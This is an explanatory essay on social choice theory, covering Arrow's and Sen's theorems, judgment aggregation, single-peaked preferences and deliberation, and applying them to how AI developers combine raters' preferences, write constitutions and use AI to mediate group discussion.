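The inference that voters feel more strongly about options they rank further apart is weaker than the theorem. It holds on average, but a voter may barely care whether she gets her first choice or her last. The Borda count also treats one voter who ranks A two places above B as exactly balancing two voters who rank B one place above A. Maskin acknowledges that this is a comparison between people, and that none of his conditions mentions such comparisons.

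The observer must also have no special knowledge about the options, and that assumption fails if someone can fill the list with copies. Ten paraphrases of one AI answer, ranked between A and B, would make the gap between A and B look large even if nobody strongly preferred one to the other. Halpern and colleagues note that language models often generate such near-duplicates.

Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, weaken independence differently and arrive at a rule called Split Cycle, which disregards the smallest majority in every majority cycle. There is no cycle among the five voters, and A beats both B and C before and after the change, so Split Cycle picks A both times. Choosing between the two weaker conditions therefore reopens the dispute between Borda and Condorcet over whether the size of a majority should matter when a Condorcet winner exists.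 A third approach is to ask voters for grades, such as "good" or "poor", instead of rankings. Late in his life Arrow accepted that his theorem doesn't cover rules that use grades.

### What the theorem shows about AI

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback. He treats the raters as voters and the exchanges they compare as options. Even if the raters represent the users perfectly, the developer still needs a rule for combining their preferences. By Arrow's theorem, any such rule that is transitive and meets the unanimity and independence conditions gives all the power to one rater. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers align a system while treating every rater equally. He also uses Sen's theorem about individual rights to conclude that no democratic procedure can align a system with all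 its users.

The first conclusion doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that no rule meets all five of his conditions, but many rules, including the Borda count and plurality rule, treat voters equally. Both violate independence, which equal treatment doesn't require. No single rule stands out as the right one, but that is because several reasonable rules remain once a group gives up independence.

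In Mishra's example, 30 percent of raters rank three exchanges A, B, C, 45 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. Plurality picks B, which has 45 percent of the first places. Instant runoff eliminates C and then picks A by 55 percent to 45. Mishra reports that plurality picks A and that majority rule on ranked ballots picks B, so he seems to have switched the two. The preferences also form a majority cycle, since 55 percent of raters prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A. Many raters will have a complaint whichever rule the developer uses, but neither plurality nor instant runoff makes any of them a dictator.

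Some of Mishra's practical advice holds up without the stronger claim, such as his recommendation that developers publish their voting rule in a model's documentation. Two companies could hire raters with the same preferences and still produce different models if they combined those preferences differently. An outside auditor who didn't know the voting rules couldn't tell whether the difference came from the raters or from the rules.

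Conitzer and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the theorem, treating it as a reason to study the benefits and drawbacks of the rules that become available when independence is weaker, and to choose one deliberately. Developers already give up independence, usually without saying so. Halpern and colleagues explain that under idealized conditions, standard training produces a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda scores. Such a model has no dictator, but its ranking of two answers can depend on how raters compared them with other answers. Few people are in a position to notice this effect, because the other answers are usually whatever a model happened to generate, whereas in an election the public can see the list of candidates and object to it.

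People have drawn opposing lessons about democracy from Arrow's theorem. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Amartya Sen (2014) thinks that the theorem and the research it inspired have made people much better at reasoning about collective decisions. Riker's argument counts against a developer's claim that a model simply does what the public wants, since the public's rankings may support different answers under different rules. It has less force against a legislature or company that chooses a rule openly and explains which of Arrow's conditions it has given up.

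The theorem also does not show how often a rule will fail. A rule violates a condition if it fails in even one profile or pair of profiles, however unlikely. Arrow later said he had proved only that every system can work badly at times. Majority voting fails his conditions because it can produce cycles, yet more than 99 percent of the public elections Todd and Volić examined had a Condorcet winner.

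Some decisions about AI don't need a group ranking. A chatbot can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, so its users don't have to agree on a tone. Mishra similarly suggests building models for particular groups of users. But if the members of one of these groups disagree about three or more options and have to share one answer, Arrow's theorem still applies to them. Some choices also can't vary from user to user. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, that decision also affects the people who wanted it withheld.

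## Individual rights and logically connected questions

Groups often want things from a voting rule that Arrow's conditions don't cover. They may want to let individuals decide some matters for themselves, such as what to read or ask an assistant in private. They may also need consistent answers to several logically connected questions. Each of these aims has its own impossibility theorem.

### Sen's paradox

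Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that individual rights can conflict even with a preference that everyone shares. The problem is therefore not specific to majority rule, which people sometimes call illiberal because a majority could vote on the color of your walls.

Sen kept two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and unanimity, and added one that he called minimal liberalism. It requires that at least two people each be decisive over some pair of options, meaning that the group ranks the pair as that person does. The two options might differ only in whether that person reads a certain book. Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always find an option that no other option beats. As Mishra points out, the theorem doesn't require transitivity or independence. Weakening independence therefore allows a group to use the Borda count but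 doesn't avoid Sen's result.

In Sen's example, two men whom commentators call Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it, Prude reads it, Lewd reads it |
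| Lewd | Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, nobody reads it |

Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, and that choice is his to make, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Lewd has the same right over his own reading and would rather read the book than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both men prefer that Prude read it rather than Lewd, so by unanimity "Prude" beats "Lewd". Every option loses to another, which leaves the group with no option it can choose.

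The same conflict can arise over an AI assistant. Suppose Maya and her brother Tom both like to gamble, and the assistant can give betting tips. Each would like the tips but cares more that the other doesn't get them, because each worries about the other's gambling.

| Who gets betting tips | Maya's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maya only | 1st | 4th |
| Neither | 2nd | 2nd |
| Both | 3rd | 3rd |
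| Tom only | 4th | 1st |

If Maya and Tom each have the right to decide about their own tips, Maya's right rules out "neither", because she prefers "Maya only". It also rules out "Tom only", because she prefers "both". Tom's right rules out "Maya only", because he prefers "both". That leaves "both", but Maya and Tom prefer "neither", so unanimity rules it out too.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither acted selfishly. The economist Ben Fine noticed the link with Sen's example in 1975. Such a dilemma could badly confuse a developer who wanted to know what users like Maya and Tom prefer, because they would all support a ban on betting tips for everyone in a survey but would all have switched the tips on in their own settings.

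The conflict depends on how strongly people feel about each other's affairs. If Maya and Tom each cared more about getting tips than about keeping them from the other, they would both prefer "both" to "neither", and neither their rights nor unanimity would rule out "both". Sen's theorem shows that rights and unanimity are incompatible under some preferences, but they may be compatible under most.

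Mishra's own example is less convincing. Two raters compare three statements that a model might make about a political party, one hostile to it, one defending it and one neutral. He gives each rater the right to decide between the neutral statement and one of the partisan ones, arguing that nobody should have to reveal their politics. But a single answer that goes to every user isn't private to either rater, and a developer can protect the raters by keeping their ratings anonymous. The paradox fits better when an assistant does something separately for each person and other people still care about what it does.

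### Replies to Sen

The conflict disappears if a rule excludes preferences about other people's private affairs. Maya and Tom then both get tips. Their shared preference for "neither" has no effect because it comes entirely from their worries about each other.

It is difficult to decide which preferences to ignore. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, calls preferences about what others receive "nosy". Its examples include wanting to keep bomb-building instructions from other people, to protect their personal data and to see them treated fairly. A developer who ignored all of these would build a dangerous system. So the developer needs some prior view of what is private, and the preferences themselves don't provide one. For example, if Tom bets from an account he shares with Maya, his gambling is partly her business.

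Caring about other people doesn't have to cause a conflict either. Maya's worry is paternalistic, since she wants to withhold something Tom wants for himself. If she wanted Tom to have whatever he thinks is good for him, she would be glad for him to get the tips. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) shows that when nobody's preferences are paternalistic, unanimity and John Stuart Mill's liberal principle recommend the same changes.

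Other critics think Sen described rights wrongly. When two economists made this objection, Sen replied in 1971 that they had questioned his definition of liberalism but not the theorem. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested an alternative in 1974, which several economists later developed. In their view, a right is control over one's own actions. Tom has a right over his betting tips if he can switch them on or off and nobody can stop him, whether or not he likes the overall outcome.

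Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's condition often conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right. For example, two colleagues might each pick a blue or a white shirt without consulting the other. One wants the shirts to match and the other wants them to differ, so whatever they wear, one of them will wish they had picked the other shirt. If Sen's condition covered both people's shirts, it would rule out every outcome, even though both chose freely.

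Treating rights as control clearly implies that a developer should give each user a switch. But Suzumura doesn't claim that this view removes Sen's impossibility. Maya and Tom would both switch the tips on and get an outcome they both rank third, when they could have had one they both rank second.

Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. Karni calls these alienable rights in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. If Prude insists on his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better by waiving his right and reading the book himself, which is the outcome Lewd likes best.

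Maya and Tom could also agree to give up the tips, but each would then gain by secretly switching them back on. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, such as a lock that neither can remove alone. That may suit two people who know each other, but millions of users can't negotiate with one another. A developer that removes the feature because it assumes they would all have agreed is imposing a ban that none of them accepted.

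### Combining judgments

Sen's paradox arises when different people have authority over different choices. A similar problem can arise when the whole group votes separately on each of several logically connected questions.

Suppose an assistant should answer a certain kind of question if the user is an adult and the information is low-risk, and otherwise refuse. Three reviewers consider a question about combining two medicines, from a user whose age is unclear.

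| Reviewer | Is the user an adult? | Is the information low-risk? | Should the assistant answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly, yet a majority accepts each condition for answering and a majority still wants the assistant to refuse. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986, using courts as their example. Most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant breached it, yet most may also find that he isn't liable.

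This happens because different people make up each majority, and only reviewer 1 belongs to both of the majorities that accept a condition. With three conditions, nobody may belong to all three majorities. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so a majority accepts each claim, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

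List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers groups of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. Each person's judgments are complete (for each proposition, they accept either it or its negation), consistent (they never accept both) and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from the propositions they accept). No rule that meets universal domain, anonymity and systematicity can guarantee that the group's judgments will also have these qualities. Systematicity means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

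The three reviewers' judgments are enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. "The user is an adult", "the information is low-risk" and "the assistant should refuse" have two supporters each, so under anonymity and systematicity the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. It also contradicts itself if it rejects them all, because completeness then requires it to say that the assistant should answer a user who isn't an adult.

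The argument extends to any larger odd number of people. If each added pair has one person who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both, the three propositions still have equal support. In a group with an even number of people, half may want the assistant to answer and half may want it to refuse, so the group must accept both conclusions or neither.

Systematicity resembles Arrow's independence condition but is stronger, because it also requires treating every proposition the same way. The two theorems are closely related. A person who ranks A above B and B above C accepts the propositions "A is better than B" and "B is better than C", which by transitivity imply "A is better than C". Condorcet's cycle is a set of majority judgments that can't all be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows from a later, more general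 theorem about judgments.

### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The reviewers can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises (age and risk) and letting the conclusion follow, in which case the assistant answers. If they vote only on the conclusion, it refuses.

Voting on premises gives the group reasons that it can publish and use in later cases. But it can lead to a decision that nobody supports, as it would for the three employees. Voting on the conclusion avoids that but may leave the group without shared reasons. Reviewers 2 and 3 both want the assistant to refuse, but each rejects the other's reason, so their verdict gives little guidance about the next question.

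Narrow majorities on several premises can also be weak evidence for the conclusion. Suppose each condition had a 50 percent chance of holding before the vote, and each reviewer judges each condition correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of everything else. After a two-to-one vote that a condition holds, it is 70 percent likely to hold. But the chance that both conditions hold is only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so answering would be a mistake slightly more often than not. A company that votes on premises before allowing something risky has good reason to require more than a bare majority on each.

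People may also disagree about which propositions are the premises. A reviewer might be surer that the assistant should refuse than about the user's age or the risk, and revise her views on those to fit. If the group settles the questions one at a time and each decision binds the later ones, the order can decide the result. If the group starts with age and risk, it concludes that the assistant should answer. If it starts with age and whether to answer, it decides on refusal and then has to conclude that the information is risky, which only reviewer 2 believes. Whoever sets the order has the same kind of power as the chair of a board with a majority cycle.

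Some rules don't need an order. One picks the consistent set of judgments that differs from the reviewers' judgments as few times as possible. Here it produces a three-way tie, because adopting any one reviewer's set of judgments means four disagreements with the other two. Another rule accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of the group does. That prevents this kind of contradiction, but none of the propositions in the example would pass. The assistant still has to answer or refuse, so the company would need a default.

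Majority voting produces consistent judgments if people's individual judgments are similar enough. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves this for cases where people can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that person's. Reviewers who differed only in how cautious they are would fit this pattern, but the three in the example don't, because the two who want to refuse doubt different conditions.

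### Principles adopted by separate votes

A group that writes principles for an AI system by voting on each one separately can run into the same problem, as can members of the public if a company asks them to vote. Suppose that people vote on three statements:

- The assistant should always answer adults' lawful medical questions.
- The assistant should never give information that could help someone harm themselves.
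- Some lawful medical questions from adults have answers that could help someone harm themselves.

Suppose a group votes on two principles and on the claim that they conflict. If a different third of the voters rejects each of these three statements and accepts the other two, every statement passes with a two-thirds majority. The group has then adopted both principles and agreed that they conflict, although no voter accepts all three statements.

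The conflict matters because developers use these documents in training. LawAI, a research institute, describes an AI constitution as both a published statement of a company's values and a working control mechanism. Conitzer and colleagues note that in the original version of constitutional AI, the model revises its drafts to fit one principle at a time. If two principles conflict, the training examples will push the model in different directions depending on which principle was used for each revision. The developers might not notice, and the model's behavior would then depend on details of the training that nobody voted on.

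Many principles leave room for judgment. A group can consistently tell an assistant to give weight to both access to medical information and the prevention of self-harm. But someone still has to decide how much weight each deserves, and separate votes on whether to include them don't settle that.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a newer approach that uses machine learning to condense many people's reasons and stated values into a short list of candidate principles. Knowing the reasons can help developers notice when people support the same answer on incompatible grounds. However, every principle on the list could represent many people even if no one would accept the whole list.

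A group can reduce the risk by voting on complete drafts instead of separate principles, though with three or more drafts it faces the problems that Arrow identified. It can also test a list of principles on difficult cases before adopting it, and bring any conflicts back to the voters.

### The four-stage sequence

Prasad suggests dividing decisions about an AI system's values into four stages, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls and from Arrow. Rawls set out the stages in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he referred readers to Arrow's remarks on how a society might choose its own way of making decisions:

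1. People agree on principles of justice in an imaginary situation that Rawls called the original position. They are behind a "veil of ignorance", which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, hides their personal characteristics and their ideas of a good life from them.
2. A constitutional convention settles basic rights and the procedures for making laws.
3. A legislature makes laws within those limits.
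4. Judges and officials apply the laws to particular cases.

People know more about their circumstances at each successive stage, and their decisions limit the later stages. For an AI assistant, a constitution might settle which choices belong to each user and how the group votes on everything else. A legislature or company could then write rules about medical questions, and reviewers or the model would apply them. If the constitution gave users control over betting tips, even a unanimous later vote couldn't take that control away unless people first amended the constitution.

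The sequence gives a definite answer to Sen's paradox by limiting unanimity. People can still require unanimity when they choose the constitution, but it no longer overrides the private choices the constitution protects. Maya and Tom both keep their switches, but each still gets their third-ranked outcome.

The result also depends on what people know when they choose the constitution. If Maya and Tom knew their own preferences, they might unanimously choose a constitution that banned betting tips. Behind Rawls's veil, they couldn't choose on that basis, because they wouldn't know they had these worries. Real voters do know their own preferences, so anyone who wants the constitution to protect private choices needs an argument that doesn't depend on the vote, such as the value of letting people make their own mistakes.

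The sequence is more useful for connected judgments. A constitution can require in advance that reviewers vote on age and risk and that the answer follow from those votes. Nobody can then choose the order of questions to get the result they want in a particular case. A set order also helps when a group makes related decisions over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defense, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. If a majority opposes those cuts, the party may be unable to keep all three commitments. With a clear order of priority, it would know which one to give up.

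But this solution gives up systematicity, so the group may still have to act against the majority's view of a particular case. Contradictions can also arise within a single stage. Kornhauser and Sager found such a contradiction in courts, which belong to the fourth stage. The constitution may also consist of clauses that passed in separate votes, and a contradiction between them would be especially hard to fix because constitutions are usually difficult to amend.

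## When preferences are similar enough for majorities to agree

Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every possible preference profile. Many groups disagree in more orderly ways, and some patterns of disagreement prevent majority cycles.

### Single-peaked preferences

Suppose a committee of five has to decide how many months of outside testing an AI model needs before its developer can release it.

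| Member | Ranking of the options (in months), best to worst |
|---|---|
| Amir | 0, 1, 3, 6, 12 |
| Bea | 1, 3, 0, 6, 12 |
| Carl | 3, 6, 1, 12, 0 |
| Dana | 6, 3, 12, 1, 0 |
| Elif | 12, 6, 3, 1, 0 |

These preferences are single-peaked. The options form a line from least to most strict, and each member has a favorite point on it and likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. Members can rank an option on one side of their favorite either above or below an option on the other side. Two members can also have exactly opposite rankings, as Amir and Elif do.

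Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favorite is a Condorcet winner. Here the median voter is Carl, whose favorite is 3 months. In a vote between 3 months and a shorter period, Carl, Dana and Elif all choose 3, because their favorites are 3 or more and the shorter period is further from them. In a vote between 3 months and a longer period, Amir, Bea and Carl choose 3 for the same reason. The argument works for any odd number of voters, because the median voter and everyone on one side of them make up a majority.

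The theorem also rules out cycles further down the ranking. If the committee crosses 3 off the list, preferences over the other four options are still single-peaked, so one of them beats the rest. Repeating this step gives the full group ranking, which is 3, 6, 1, 12, 0.

The median depends only on the order of the favorites. If the list also included 60 months and Elif preferred that, the average favorite would rise from 4.4 months to 14, but 3 months would still win.

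Even when the options have an obvious order, preferences may not be single-peaked. On the board deciding how to release an AI model, Ruth ranked the middle option (offering the model only through the developer's service) last, and her ranking completed the cycle. On the testing committee, someone might think that one month of testing is worse than none because it would give the public false confidence.

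### Value restriction

In 1966 Amartya Sen proved a more general result. His condition, value restriction, requires that any three options include one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks in the middle, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet it because nobody ranks last the option that lies between the other two on the line. But groups without a shared line can meet it too. Suppose every board member thought open publication was either the best or the worst of three options, and members within each camp disagreed about the order of the other two. Any of the three could then come last, so the preferences would not be single-peaked, but they would meet Sen's condition because nobody would rank open publication in the middle.

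Value restriction prevents majority cycles, and the proof is short when the number of voters is odd and nobody has ties. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so if majorities prefer A to B and B to C, some voter must rank them A, B, C. If a majority also prefers C to A, some voter must rank them B, C, A and another C, A, B. Together these three rankings put every option in every place, which value restriction forbids. Longer majority cycles always contain a cycle of three, so value restriction rules them out too.

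### Why two dimensions cause trouble

Suppose a committee of three has to set two numbers: the weeks of testing before a model's release and the weeks of monitoring afterwards. Lena wants 5 weeks of each, Marc wants 15 of testing and 5 of monitoring, and Nadia wants 5 of testing and 15 of monitoring. Each member prefers whichever proposal has the shorter straight-line distance to their ideal. The table shows the distance from each proposal to each member's ideal.

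| Weeks before, weeks after | Lena | Marc | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 11, 11 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0, 11 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| 0, 0 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The committee starts with 8 weeks each of testing and monitoring. The chair proposes 11 and 11, which Marc and Nadia support. The chair then proposes 0 and 11, which Lena and Nadia support, and finally 0 and 0, which Lena and Marc support. After three majority votes, the committee has abolished testing and monitoring, although every member wanted at least five weeks of each and preferred the starting point to this result.

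In this committee, every proposal can be beaten by another. On a graph, the three ideals form a triangle. A proposal that isn't on the line through Lena's and Marc's ideals loses to one moved slightly straight toward that line, because the new one is closer to both ideals. The same holds for the other two pairs. An unbeaten proposal would therefore have to lie on all three lines, which is impossible because the three sides of a triangle share no common point.

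With more voters, a proposal can be unbeaten if the voters' ideals happen to balance around it, but a small change in one person's ideal can destroy the balance. In the 1970s the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when no such proposal exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other. Cohen concludes in *Social Choice* that knowing the voters' preferences, and that they decide by majority rule, doesn't narrow down the outcome at all.

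That conclusion relies on strong assumptions. The chair must be free to propose anything, and the members must vote for the proposal they prefer at each step without looking ahead. If Nadia had known that the chair would later propose 0 and 0, she would have voted to keep 11 and 11, which would have beaten 0 and 0 with Marc's support.

McKelvey's theorem also assumes a continuous range of options. If the only options were 8 and 8, 5 and 5, and 0 and 0, the first would beat both others. This helps explain why public elections with a few candidates nearly always have a Condorcet winner, even though voters care about many issues. A legislature that can amend a bill in any direction is closer to the theorem's assumptions.

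### How institutions restore stability

The committee could avoid the problem by voting on one number at a time. The median favorite is 5 weeks for testing and 5 for monitoring, so the committee would adopt those. No later vote on one of the numbers alone could change that. But Marc and Nadia both prefer 8 and 8 to 5 and 5, so the result is stable only because the rules prevent a vote on both numbers at once.

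The result also depends on how the committee divides the question. Suppose it votes first on the total number of weeks and then on how many more should come before release than after. The members' favorite totals are 10, 20 and 20, and their favorite differences are 0, 10 and −10. The medians are 20 and 0, so the committee adopts 10 weeks before release and 10 after, double the earlier result for each period.

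The order of the votes doesn't matter here because each member's favorite on one question doesn't depend on the answer to the other. That would change if, for example, Lena wanted long monitoring only when testing had been short. She would then have to guess the result of the second vote before voting on the first question.

Specialized committees have a similar effect. In 1979, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle described how a legislature can become stable by giving each committee control over one issue and forbidding amendments that reach beyond it. A committee on testing could then keep the current rule by declining to propose a new one, even if most legislators wanted a change. Such arrangements shift some power from whoever sets the order of votes to whoever divides up the issues and appoints the committees.

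### Whether discussion makes preferences more orderly

Some political theorists hope that discussion can bring preferences closer to single-peakedness. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing materials and spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning competing experts. Participants answer the same questions before and after.

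The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked along the same line. For the board of three, that share is two thirds, because Ines's and Omar's rankings fit the line from open to withheld and Ruth's doesn't. Two thirds is also the lowest possible share with three options and no ties. With four options, the lowest possible share is one third.

Across 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received.

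| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Low: electricity policies in Texas, sharing tax revenue among towns around New Haven | 7 | +14.1 |
| Moderate: broader goals for electricity in Texas | 3 | +11.6 |
| High: Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | −0.6 |

One explanation is that people had already talked so much about the prominent issues that a weekend of discussion added little. This finding is tentative because there were only three such issues. An experiment within the New Haven poll gives better evidence that discussion caused the rise on the less prominent ones. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, the rise on tax revenue came largely or entirely while that group was discussing it.

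The tax question also had the largest increase, from 52 to 80 percent. Participants had come closer to agreeing on what the question was about, but they were about as divided as before on the answer. The chance that two randomly chosen people had the same first choice went from 32 to 31 percent, and across all 13 issues it fell by an average of about 5 points.

List and colleagues call the first kind of agreement meta-agreement, and use energy policy to show how it could arise. People might first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and a clean environment. They then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. Finally, each person picks a favorite and prefers options closer to it. Someone who cares most about cost and someone who cares most about the environment can agree on where each option falls and still rank the options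 in opposite orders.

Participants might instead have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted, which would produce the same pattern with much less thought. The evidence against this explanation is that the share rose by about 15 points among participants who did best on factual questions at the end and by only 5 among the rest. But well-informed participants may differ in other ways, such as being more used to thinking in terms of left and right.

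All 13 issues already had a Condorcet winner before the discussions, so the study doesn't show that discussion can resolve a cycle. On eight of the issues, a different option was the Condorcet winner afterward. In the Australian poll, for example, the winner changed from a republic with a directly elected president to one whose parliament appoints the president.

### Objections to relying on discussion

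Placing options along one shared line can leave out things people care about. For example, someone who worries mainly about jobs or power cuts has no clear place on a line from cheap to clean. Critics therefore argue that meta-agreement is a strong requirement that leaves little room for pluralism. If people care about several separate things, a discussion that gets them to focus on one removes the cycle by narrowing the question.

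Others worry about groupthink. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, set out the claims that discussion makes people's views more uniform, pushes them toward an extreme, or lets some members pull the rest their way. The slightly greater variety of first choices in the Deliberative Polls counts against the claim about uniformity, but it is little evidence for or against the other two. Single-peakedness is no evidence against groupthink, since a group in which everyone copied one person's ranking would be perfectly single-peaked.

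The organizers also influence the result by choosing which options to offer. Electricity companies commissioned the six Texas polls. For a Deliberative Poll on reforming democracy, the organizers had a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists compile the proposals, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. A slanted list can change the result even when preferences are perfectly single-peaked. If the organizers left 3 months off the testing committee's list, 6 months would win, and if they left off 6 months as well, 1 month would win.

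*Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* argues that participants should be able to challenge how organizers frame a question. That would let the testing committee put 3 months back on the list. But it would also let members raise new issues, such as monitoring after release, which would bring back the instability that comes with a second dimension. A group therefore has to choose between an open agenda and a predictable vote, or at least decide when to stop adding issues.

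### Group statements written by AI

A group can also look for a new option that more of its members will accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine did this in experiments with small groups in the United Kingdom. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each member, usually one of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
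2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses those rankings to hold a simulated election. Its voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements, and the members vote again.

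In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant they had trained and offered a bonus for winning. Group members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an expert. The system was built on Chinchilla, a 2022 model much weaker than current ones.

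The groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about 8 percentage points, as in a shift from a 60–40 split to 64–36. It didn't grow in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups showed signs of a similar shift when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

This is agreement on the answer, whereas List and colleagues mainly found agreement on what the question was about. Support for a group statement may be neither kind of agreement, since people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, as Tessler and colleagues point out. A regulator who treated that endorsement as support for a policy would misread it.

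The system reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in those revised after the criticisms. But the fairness of the simulated election depends on how well the system predicts members' preferences. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that the system may misjudge the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. The real votes that follow can't fully correct these errors, because members never see the drafts the system discarded.

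Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy that designers built into the system. A designer who rewards broad approval, for instance, may get statements vague enough for both sides to accept.

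A later experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), involved 391 small groups in the United States. The quality of discussion was about 0.3 standard deviations higher when participants first talked their views through with a chatbot that didn't push them in any direction. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed.

Live facilitation had less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 225 groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities, with and without an AI facilitator. The facilitator didn't significantly increase consensus, although groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. Participants preferred having it, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but they didn't share turns more equally.

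One version of the facilitator also reduced the share of the money going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with unaided groups. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but the transcripts suggest a possible explanation. Facilitators often repeated a division of the money that one member had proposed, which could make an unusual proposal look like the natural starting point.

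## What a rule must know about preferences, and how well it can be measured

Majority rule works well when people's preferences are similar enough, but many groups can't count on that. Another way around Arrow's theorem is to collect more information than rankings contain, such as how strongly people feel or how much each has at stake. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue that this is the most promising way around the theorem.

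### What the numbers have to mean

Suppose a clinic must choose one of three settings for an AI assistant that all its patients share. The table gives each patient's well-being under each setting.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 16 | 9 | 1 |
| Quentin | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Rosa | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 22 | 18 |
| Lowest | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rankings alone produce a cycle. With the numbers, the clinic could choose A, which has the highest total, or B, which is best for whoever is worst off. But the numbers must carry enough information for the rule the clinic uses, and in 1970 Amartya Sen worked out how much each rule needs. He asked which changes to the numbers would leave the information the same, as switching from inches to centimeters does with heights. A rule must give the same result after any such change.

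Suppose first that the numbers show how strongly each patient prefers one setting to another, but that these strengths can't be compared between patients. Priya's gain from moving from C to B (8) is then larger than her gain from moving from B to A (7), but neither can be compared with Rosa's gains. Each patient has a separate scale, so the clinic may multiply any one patient's numbers by a positive constant. If it doubles Rosa's, B has the highest total, with 31. If it triples Quentin's instead, C does, with 50. All these tables contain the same information, so the clinic can't use the totals to choose a setting.

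Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds in this case. Under the independence condition, the group can compare A and B using only each patient's numbers for A and B. Rosa's are 0 and 9, but the clinic could turn them into 3 and 4, or any other two numbers in the same order, by changing the unit and zero point of her scale. So the clinic can learn only which setting she prefers from the two numbers, and Arrow's proof still applies. The strength of a preference can be measured only by comparison with a third option, which independence excludes.

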